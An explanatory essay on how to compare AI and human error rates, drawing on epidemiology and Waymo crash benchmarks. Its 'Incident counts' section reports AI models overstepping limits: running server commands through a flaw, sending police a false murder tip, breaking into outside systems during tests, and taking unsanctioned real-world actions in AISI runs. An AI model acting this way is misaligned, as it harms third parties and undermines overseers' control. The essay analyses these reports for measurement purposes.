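| Cause of death | Deaths | Expected, standard method | Ratio | Expected, corrected method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2,428 | 1,693 | 1.4 | 2,167 | 1.1 |
| Lung cancer | 549 | 149 | 3.7 | 186 | 3.0 |

The miners suffered 735 more deaths than expected by the standard method, and 261 more after correction. Mining was clearly dangerous on either calculation, since lung cancer killed about three times as many miners as expected.

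The error is clearest among the 587 men who were at least 50 in 1960. All but two had died by 2005. The standard method predicted only 443 deaths, which implies that about a quarter of the men would otherwise have been alive at 96 or older. The corrected method predicted 579 deaths.

That brings the corrected ratio for the older men close to 1, as if mining had done them no harm, even though they lived 9,542 years in total during the study, compared with 11,203 expected, a loss of almost three years each. Nearly everyone in such a group dies eventually, so over a long period the analyst learns little from a count of deaths and needs to look at rates or years lost. Similarly, if a study of AI users runs long enough for almost everyone to encounter at least one error, the share of users who have done so will look similar for a good model and a bad one.

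How much this correction matters for AI depends on how strongly people react to errors. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors reduced demand for the tool, but much less sharply than in the example above, where a single error ends all use. The correction may be close to zero for errors that users never notice, such as a wrong figure in a tax return that nobody audits.

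### The healthy worker effect

Even the corrected method assumes that the reference rates suit the group. This assumption often fails for workers, who are healthier on average than the general population because the latter includes people too ill to work. Epidemiologists call the resulting bias the healthy worker effect. It resembles the advantage of newly insured people, except that employers rather than insurers do the screening.

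Ker, Tsai and Guo (2021), in *Application of Standardized Proportional Mortality Ratio to the Assessment of Health Risk*, studied 10,229 employees of a Taiwanese telecommunications company who worked in buildings with rooms full of backup batteries. The batteries released small amounts of acid mist, a known cause of cancer. The employees' standardized mortality ratio (SMR) was 0.42 for all causes, meaning fewer than half the expected deaths, and 0.64 for cancer. These low ratios are more likely due to the company's health examinations at hiring, good pay and medical insurance than to any benefit from working near the batteries.

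Ker and colleagues tried to avoid the bias by calculating the share of deaths due to cancer. This share was 1.46 times as high as in the general population, and the share due to stomach cancer was 2.94 times as high. They regard this as a sign of a possible hazard, but the evidence is weak. If good health protects employees from accidents and heart disease more than from cancer, cancer's share of deaths will be higher than in the general population even if the mist is harmless. Breslow and Day give this explanation for a similar result among foundry workers. The stomach cancer figure is also based on only eight deaths.

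Comparing workers with one another is usually better than comparing them with the general population. *Dioxins and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality* (Humblet, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2008) reviewed studies of 12 groups exposed to dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants. Most simple comparisons with the general population found no increase in deaths from heart disease. The best studies measured exposure in more detail and compared heavily exposed people with lightly exposed people from the same group. All four of these that reported on ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, found that deaths from it rose with exposure. But few of the studies adjusted for smoking or diet, so some doubt remains.

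AI models can benefit from a similar kind of selection. Suppose a firm records its tax questions only as "routine" or "hard". Within the hard category, the model and the staff both get 5% of the fairly hard questions wrong and 20% of the very hard ones. If a cautious manager gives the model mostly the fairly hard ones (80% of its hard questions, against 20% of the staff's), the model's error rate on hard questions will be 8% and the staff's 17%. Standardising by the recorded category does not remove this gap, although the model and the staff are equally accurate at each level of difficulty.

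Sending difficult cases to people has the same effect. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a workflow in which the system releases an AI answer only if it passes a verifier, and the organisation limits the error rate among released answers. That is the right rate for someone who receives those answers, but it does not measure the model's performance on all tasks. Suppose the system releases answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, and 14 of them (2%) are wrong. Staff answer the other 300 and get 30 (10%) wrong. The model's error rate appears to be a fifth of the staff's. But if the staff would have got 21 of the model's 700 questions wrong, the model's error rate relative to theirs on the same questions is 14/21, or 0.67.

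Selection can also make a model look worse, for instance when employees do the routine work themselves and turn to AI only when they are stuck. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) is a theoretical study in which workers can choose a different way of working with AI at each level of difficulty. So the mix of tasks a model receives in practice depends partly on what its users think it can do.

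The best solution is to randomly assign a sample of tasks to the model or to people, which tends to balance even the differences nobody recorded. Where that is impossible, analysts can look for signs of selection. *Negative Control Outcomes and the Analysis of Standardized Mortality Ratios* (Richardson, Keil and colleagues, 2015) proposes using a negative control outcome, one that the exposure should not affect. In tax work, employers' mistakes on wage statements could serve this purpose, because neither the model nor the staff cause them. If such mistakes are half as common in the model's cases as in the staff's, the model has probably been getting cleaner files.

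### Choosing the weights

An analyst who standardises error rates has to decide how much each kind of task should count. Weighting tasks by the model's actual use measures its effect on current users. In the original example, the model makes 14 fewer errors than people would per 1,000 of these tasks. Weighting tasks by the work people do now estimates the effect of the model taking over that work, where it would make 11 fewer errors per 1,000. The ratio of model errors to human errors is lower on the human mix, but the model prevents more errors on its own mix because that mix has more hard tasks, where errors are more common.

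Weights can also reflect severity. Breslow and Day mention a 1950 proposal by William Haenszel to weight death rates by the years of working life lost, so that a 30-year-old's death counts more than a 60-year-old's. For tax advice, the weight could be the average cost of an error.

The table below compares the original model with a second model that makes errors on 0.5% of routine tasks and 15% of hard ones. In the last row, an error on a hard task counts as much as ten errors on routine tasks.

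| Weights | Ratio for the original model | Ratio for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's mix (40% hard) | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| People's mix (10% hard) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| People's mix, adjusted for severity | 0.79 | 1.12 |

The original model beats people on both kinds of task, so its ratio stays between 0.5 and 0.83 whatever the weights. The other model is better than people at routine tasks and worse at hard ones, so the weights determine whether it looks safer or more dangerous overall.

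Breslow and Day describe stomach cancer rates that kept rising with age in Iceland but appeared to decline among the oldest people in Miyagi, Japan. Iceland's overall rate therefore looks higher relative to Miyagi's when the standard population has more old people. They advise against using a single summary figure when the ratio between two populations' rates varies this much with age. A developer whose comparison with humans varies this much between tasks should publish the error rate for each kind of task, so that users can apply weights that match their own work.

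Breslow and Day also recommend a published standard mix over one that the investigator makes up. For AI, this would prevent developers from choosing the mix that most flatters their own model, though someone would first have to agree on the standard. (Analysts of automated driving do something similar when they reweight human crash rates by location.)

A standard mix should weight each topic by its share of users' tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents a model's knowledge as points scattered along a line of possible tasks, with larger errors in the wider gaps between them. Users' tasks are more likely to fall in wide gaps because those gaps take up more of the line. If one gap is three times as wide as another, three-quarters of the tasks in the two gaps fall in the wider one. An evaluator who gives both gaps equal weight will underestimate the errors that users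 encounter.

### What nobody recorded

Analysts can adjust only for recorded details, and adjusting for each further detail may change the answer. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five AI coding agents. Projects accepted 79.8% of the requests that an agent submitted alone but 53.8% of those that listed a co-author, usually a person, so human help seemed to make acceptance less likely.

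The mix of agents explained that result. OpenAI's Codex submitted 65% of the requests, had a high acceptance rate and rarely listed a co-author. Human help seemed very valuable when requests from the same agent were compared. Among requests from GitHub Copilot, those with a co-author had an acceptance rate 41 percentage points higher than those without. For another agent, Devin, the difference was 34 points.

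This second result also weakened with further adjustment. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project, Devin's difference fell to less than 2 points. Copilot's was still 36 points, but it fell to 24 after they adjusted for the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in each request. Among requests with more than one commit, Copilot's difference was about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. That comparison included only 38 Copilot requests without a co-author, so it could have missed a real difference of up to about 22 points.

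Adjusting for commits at all is also debatable. A person who improves a request will often add commits to it, so the number of commits may be partly a result of the help. Adjusting for a result of the thing being studied can hide a real effect. The same problem arises when someone rates task difficulty afterwards, since a question may look hard only because the model got it wrong. Evaluators should therefore label difficulty before anyone starts the work.

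Yu and colleagues could not adjust for the size of the request, the type of task or the reviewer's experience. The type of task can matter a great deal. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), acceptance rates ranged from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for changes meant to improve a program's performance, a much larger gap than the differences between agents on most types of task. Part of the gap between task types may reflect more lenient reviews of simple changes.

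Analysts can calculate how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain their result. Suppose missing paperwork triples the error rate and affects half of the people's cases but only a quarter of the model's. Two equally good performers would then have a relative rate of 0.75, enough to explain the 0.77 in the original example. Judging whether such a difference is plausible requires knowing how the firm assigns its work. If the firm never noted which clients brought incomplete papers, analysts cannot later separate the preparers' mistakes from those that began with the client.

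## From single tasks to a whole deployment

A model can have a lower error rate than people on every kind of task and still increase the total number of errors, because people may use it for far more tasks. Suppose people do 1 million tasks a year and make errors on 2% of them, or 20,000. A model then takes over the work, does 5 million tasks a year and makes errors on 1%, or 50,000. The task-level comparison, which compares error rates within one kind of task, gives a relative rate of 0.5. The deployment-level comparison, which compares all outcomes with and without the model, also depends on what would have happened to the other 4 million tasks without it.

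| Without the model, the extra 4 million tasks | Errors without the model | Errors with the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| would not have happened | 20,000 | 50,000 | +30,000 |
| would have had a 3% error rate by some worse method | 140,000 | 50,000 | −90,000 |

The model performs the same in both rows. It lowers the total if the worse method would have handled more than a quarter of the extra tasks, and raises it otherwise.

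### Induced and displaced activity

Displaced activity is work that the model takes over from some other method, and induced activity is work that happens only because the model is available. Most deployments involve both. To calculate the overall effect, an analyst sorts the model's tasks by what would have happened without it and adds up the differences:

change in harm = Σ N<sub>j</sub> × (m<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>) + S

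N<sub>j</sub> is the number of tasks that would otherwise have gone to alternative *j*, m<sub>j</sub> is the model's average harm per task on them, and r<sub>j</sub> is the average harm per task under that alternative. S stands for side effects on work the model does not do. Each group of tasks has its own rates because the mix of tasks can differ between groups.

Leaving a task undone can also cause harm. In the earlier health example, half of the people who needed urgent care and got no advice failed to seek it. Tasks that people do only because the model is available can therefore reduce harm, if leaving them undone is dangerous enough. At the tax firm in the earlier example, the 1,800 extra memos a year came with 50 more serious errors. If the clients would otherwise have guessed, the model breaks even when about 2.8% of those guesses (50 of 1,800) would have led to an equally serious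 error. Any other benefits of the memos would lower that threshold.

Side effects are easy to overlook because they appear in somebody else's records. Suppose the people in the first example now do a different million tasks, but interruptions to check the model's work raise their error rate on those tasks from 2% to 2.5%. That adds 5,000 errors that no test of the model would reveal. Side effects can also reach outsiders. If taxpayers send the IRS five times as many letters, its staff may answer each one less carefully.

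Users can say what they would have done without the model, but they may misremember or guess. It is more reliable to give a random half of a group access to the model and count all the tasks each half completes, with or without it. If 1,000 people with access complete 5,000 tasks, all with the model, and 1,000 people without access complete 3,000, then about 2,000 of the model's tasks are induced (they would not have been done without it) and about 3,000 are displaced (they would have been done another way).

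### When errors happen together

Total harm also depends on whether errors occur independently. With a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors over 10,000 tasks is 100. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose all errors come from a single fault that has a 1% chance of being present and ruins every task if it is. The expected number is still 100, but the total is either 0 or 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 995.

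Most real cases lie between these extremes. For *n* tasks with error probability *p*, where any two tasks' errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.01 between tasks increases the standard deviation in this example from 10 to about 100. Over thousands of tasks, a correlation that is hard to notice between any two of them can account for most of the variation in the total.

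The spread matters because people can usually correct only a limited number of errors at once. Suppose a tax office can fix 200 wrong returns a month. If errors are independent, the number of wrong returns almost never exceeds 200. With the shared fault, the office has a 1% chance each month of being left with 9,800 wrong returns, which averages out to 98 uncorrected errors a month. Both models have the same error rate, but the shared fault leaves far more errors uncorrected on average. Insurers worry about faults that many customers share for the same reason.

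Shared faults have one advantage over independent errors, which is that someone can fix them all at once. If the office detects the fault after 500 returns and stops using the model, the average falls from 100 errors a month to 5. Whether correlation makes a deployment more dangerous therefore depends heavily on monitoring and on whether the harm is reversible. The office can usually correct a wrong refund, but the harm from a wrong dose of medicine may be permanent.

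Ordinary task-level tests are poor at finding such faults. If the fault is absent during the test, the model makes no errors no matter how many tasks the evaluator includes, and the actuaries' "3/n" bound is far too optimistic.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every institution uses the same model and their errors become perfectly correlated. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled the idea mathematically in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, noisier evaluators would.

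A medical example shows how this can happen without any increase in volume. Suppose two people read every scan, and a tumour goes untreated only if both miss it. Each reader misses 10% of tumours independently, so 1% go untreated. A model misses only 6%. Replacing one reader with the model lowers the untreated share to 0.6%. But if the model replaces both readers and makes the same mistakes each time, the second reading adds nothing, and 6% go untreated. Each reading is more accurate than before, yet six times as many patients are harmed. (Human readers often miss the same tumours too, so the real increase would probably be smaller.)

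Copies of one model tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents were wrong on the same forecasting questions. The average correlation between agents running the same model was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 across the model families listed. At the average correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than about 1.5. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

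Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, where questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared between models.

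Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants at random, the expected share rejected by all 20 was 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected by all 20. This shows how shared judgements can shut applicants out of every firm, but random ranking is a poor stand-in for human recruiters, who would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. To compare the models with people, we would need to know what share of applicants 20 human recruiters would all reject.

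*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that models may agree because some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. But if both always get the easy half right and independently get 60% of the hard half right, the difference in difficulty alone raises that figure to 76%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in the leaderboard data, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

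A second experiment complicates this result. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shared looked like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, these hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on how the analyst defines independence and on which models and questions the sample includes. Nikhil Garg, who worked on both papers, was partly revising his own earlier conclusion.

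The reason models fail together makes little difference to an estimate of total harm. If ten clinics use ten different models and all ten fail on the same unusual case, the patients are harmed just as much even if the case was hard. Difficulty matters when comparing the models with people, who might have failed on that case too.

The evidence on people is mixed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that dermatologists judging skin images were even more likely than the models to succeed or fail on the same cases, but the models' shared outcomes showed racial disparities that the dermatologists' did not. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four models on spotting fake legal evidence. Correlations were 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. This suggests that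 a person is a better check on a model than a second model is, though it does not show how much people resemble one another.

### Chatbot users in distress

The difference between the two levels matters especially for people who talk to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, the first group contains about 1.2 million people and the second about 560,000.

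These estimates are sensitive to small classification errors because the signs are rare. Suppose 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning, and an automated classifier detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 2,200 people, nearly half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that later figures may not be comparable with these because its methods may change. A change in the share in a later update would therefore not be enough to establish a trend.

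It is tempting to compare the 0.15% with a survey of how many adults have had suicidal thoughts in the past year. But the two figures measure different things:

- **Period.** If 0.15% of users show signs each week and they are always the same people, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If they are different people every week, it is 7.8%. The weekly figure is compatible with anything in between.
- **Evidence.** A survey asks everyone the same question, whereas OpenAI can count only what users type. Someone with a suicide plan who asks only for recipes does not appear in its figure.
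- **Population.** ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and country, among other things. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

Even a survey that matched on all three would measure how common distress is, not whether the chatbot caused it. Prevalence, the share of people who have a condition at a given time, is roughly the rate of new cases multiplied by how long each case lasts. A chatbot that made episodes last twice as long would double the prevalence without causing any new cases. Distress could also be common among users of a chatbot that people found helpful in a crisis, just as a hospital has many sick people in it.

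OpenAI's measures of the chatbot's replies are closer to a task-level comparison, but they compare it with an earlier model. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the number of such conversations nearly tripled, the total number of inadequate replies would return to its earlier level. On a set of conversations about suicide chosen for their difficulty, the updated model followed the guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI states that these error rates do not represent ordinary use, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would not show how many people receive inadequate replies. The guidelines are also an imperfect measure, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

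To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without it. They could randomly offer half of a large group of volunteers free access and encouragement to use the chatbot, then follow everyone for a year. They would measure distress in both halves with the same questionnaires and health records, because chat logs exist only for users. Random assignment would even out the number of people in each half who were already unwell.

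Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 0.5% of people have a serious crisis in a year and the chatbot raises or lowers that rate by a tenth. Researchers would need about 330,000 people in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if everyone in one half used the chatbot and nobody in the other did. If the encouragement only raised use from 40% to 60%, the difference between the halves would be a fifth as large, and researchers would need about 8 million people in each. They could use a more common outcome, such as a score on a distress questionnaire, but a small change in average scores might reveal little about crises.

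Companies can more easily randomise which version of a model their existing users get. When a developer releases an update gradually, the people still waiting for it form a comparison group. The developer should have a safety rule for ending the comparison early if one version is clearly worse. This design only compares the new version with the old one, so it cannot show whether people would be better off with no chatbot at all.

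### Incident counts

Developers also publish reports of individual incidents, which can be mistaken for a record of total harm. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories of behaviour on real websites, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and submitting a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The "4" in the headline is the number of categories, so the number of incidents could be much higher.

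Without those figures, the report can establish that each kind of behaviour is possible and that Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent it. This is enough for some decisions. Anthropic did not need an error rate to justify its decision to suspend live internet access in all its internal evaluations. But the report cannot show whether Claude does such things more often than it did last year, or more often than other models or people do.

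One of the cases shows how hard it would be to compare the model with people. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its rate of false tips could be calculated over all the pages it visited or only those with a form that reaches the police. That rate could be compared with the rate for members of the public who send false tips, or for paid website testers given the same instructions. The testers are the better match, but few employers would have recorded how often their testers sent false tips.

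The count also depends on how long and how hard someone looks. Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). If a company discovers only 40% of incidents within two months, four known incidents from the past two months suggest that about ten occurred. The count may also rise only because the company has searched more transcripts.

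Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found no further cases as serious.

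| Exposure | Incidents found | Incidents per million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests believed to have internet access (141,000) | 3 | 21 |
| Transcripts flagged for review (9.2 million) | 4 | 0.4 |
| All transcripts scanned (481 million) | 4 | 0.008 |

The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest. The first row is closest to a useful rate, because a model without internet access cannot break into an outside system. But even that rate is a poor guide to future tests, because the four incidents are closer to one shared fault than to four independent events. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

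The search method also raises doubt because Claude was reviewing transcripts from Claude models. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Recognising a break-in is a different task from answering a multiple-choice question, so the problem may be smaller here. Having people check a sample of the transcripts would help settle this.

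The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted how often Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations. It found such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions would probably be between 11% and 35%. The conditions were unusual because the model had a hacking task and internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. To compare the 21% with a human rate, AISI would have to give human security testers the same task, access and instructions.

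### Which decisions need which comparison

Evaluators can run task-level comparisons before release, and they can attribute a difference to the model because everything else stays the same. These comparisons also need far fewer cases. Suppose a model cuts the share of tax returns with errors from 60% to 30%. A test with about 40 returns in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model handles 2% of all returns, the national share falls only from 60% to 59.4%, and detecting that change with the same reliability would take audits of about 105,000 returns both before and after the release. Even then, a change in the tax code might have caused the drop.

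Only deployment-level comparisons capture changes in volume, shared faults and effects on other people's work. They are essential when the model is likely to change how much of an activity takes place, for example by making an expensive activity cheap.

Volume hardly matters for a tax preparer with a fixed number of returns, so a task-level comparison on similar returns is usually enough. The same is true of a developer choosing between two versions of a model for the same users, unless one version is so much more convenient that people use it far more. A court deciding whether a piece of advice was negligent also needs to look at the task, because the model's benefit to other users does not make that advice careful.

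A regulator deciding whether to let a chatbot give the public medical advice needs a deployment-level comparison, as does a health service that wants to know whether emergency departments will be busier. Someone deciding how many staff are needed to correct errors, or how much money to set aside for claims, needs the spread of possible totals as well as the average.

Evidence about a whole deployment usually comes after the decision to deploy, but a gradual release can provide some of it earlier. A company could first require the model to do better than people on individual tasks, then introduce it in a randomly chosen tenth of its offices. It would count all tasks and errors in those offices and the others, whether people or the model did the work. This would capture any extra activity the model induces and most side effects within the company. It would not show what happens when one fault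 reaches every office at once, so before expanding further the company should also test how quickly it can detect a fault and switch the model off.

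## Automated driving as a worked case

Researchers have compared AI with people more thoroughly in driving than in almost any other activity. Exposure is measured in miles for both human and automated drivers, and US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the government. The best-known comparison comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for the human drivers Waymo uses as its reference class.

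### Matching roads, vehicles and places

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It also uses figures from the counties where it operates, because crash rates vary too much between places for a national average to be a fair comparison.

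Crash risk varies within a county, and robotaxis go where their customers are, often in dense districts with more crashes per mile. Waymo therefore divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drive there, a form of the standardisation that epidemiologists use. In release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) reported that this step raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 on data up to July 2024, an increase of 29%. The step makes Waymo look better, but without it the benchmark would compare the company's city-centre driving with human driving that includes quiet suburbs. Waymo publishes its mileage for each cell, so outsiders can check the calculation.

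Waymo cannot match its human benchmark to the times of day its cars drive, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Whether this favours Waymo or human drivers is unclear. According to Waymo, human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fleet that works many late hours should be compared with a higher human crash rate. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, argue that night driving gives driverless cars an advantage because they meet less traffic. Both points may be right, since a larger share of the people on the road at that hour are probably drunk or tired.

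The crash data for driverless cars and human drivers also have to count the same events. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact a driverless car made, while the police rarely hear about a scratched bumper. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause an injury or inflate an airbag. It counts an injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into a Waymo car's lane. The car had not caused the rider's injury, but Waymo included the crash because human crash records would have included it.

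### Crashes that nobody reported

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo has to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, so it adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes. If police records contain 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the adjustment divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

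Multiplying 3.77 by 0.68 removes the correction and gives 2.56. The table also shows the result without the location weighting, assuming the weighting still raises the benchmark by 29%.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's relative rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Without location weighting | 2.92 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.26 | 74% |
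| Without either | 1.98 | 0.34 | 66% |

The uncorrected figure probably understates Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, because it compares all of the company's known injury crashes with only the human crashes reported to police. But the 32% underreporting rate is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The reduction would be 79% if people in these cities failed to report only 20% of injury crashes, and 86% if they failed to report 45%.

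Crashes that inflated an airbag in any vehicle are a better check, because Waymo's method makes no such correction for them. Waymo had 0.29 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.61, so Waymo's rate was also 82% lower on this measure. Some human airbag crashes go unreported too, so the true reduction may be larger.

There is less evidence about the worst outcomes. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The company does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the human rate in the independent study described below, 271 million miles would produce only about six fatal crashes.

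### The effect of place

The overall benchmark conceals large differences between cities.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

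Waymo's injury crash rates are fairly similar everywhere, though slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A car with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is therefore 90% below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars drive much better in San Francisco.

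San Francisco also strongly affects the overall result. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected at human rates. The reduction across the other four areas is 73%. The San Francisco benchmark therefore deserves the closest scrutiny, and it is where the independent study differs most from Waymo's.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A mistake with units can make a driverless fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo illustrates this with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same record as either driver, but it looks twice as bad if its rate is compared with their combined rate of 0.5.

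The fair comparison is between crashed vehicles on both sides. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Published summaries often list only the number of crashes, so the mistake is easy to make. If an analyst divided Waymo's injury benchmark by the national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, the benchmark would fall to about 2.1 and the reduction from 82% to 68%. (Counting injured people instead of vehicles creates another problem, because that rate shifts as the fleet grows.)

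### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, removed minor incidents from the driverless record instead of adding unreported crashes to the human record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded those that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. This left 736 incidents.

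The three researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They tried to ignore damage to expensive sensors and the famous company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles.

| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
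|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, a figure IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives. The difference means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there, when human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than theirs.

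The overall reduction of 68% and Waymo's 82% describe different events. The 68% covers every crash that a reasonable person would report, including those that damaged only property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. Their injury-crash rates, 0.28 for the cars and 1.49 for people, are both much lower than Waymo's. They excluded some minor injuries from the cars' record, such as when someone complained of pain but left the scene, and they did not add unreported crashes to the human record. These choices lowered both rates, so their effects on the percentage reduction largely cancelled out.

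The human rates behind the two studies agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco. Waymo's injury benchmark, without its correction for unreported crashes, is 1.33 in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, while the IIHS figures are 1.33 and 1.73. The closeness may be partly luck, because the two studies cover different periods. In San Francisco, Waymo's uncorrected benchmark is 4.56 and the IIHS figure is 1.27.

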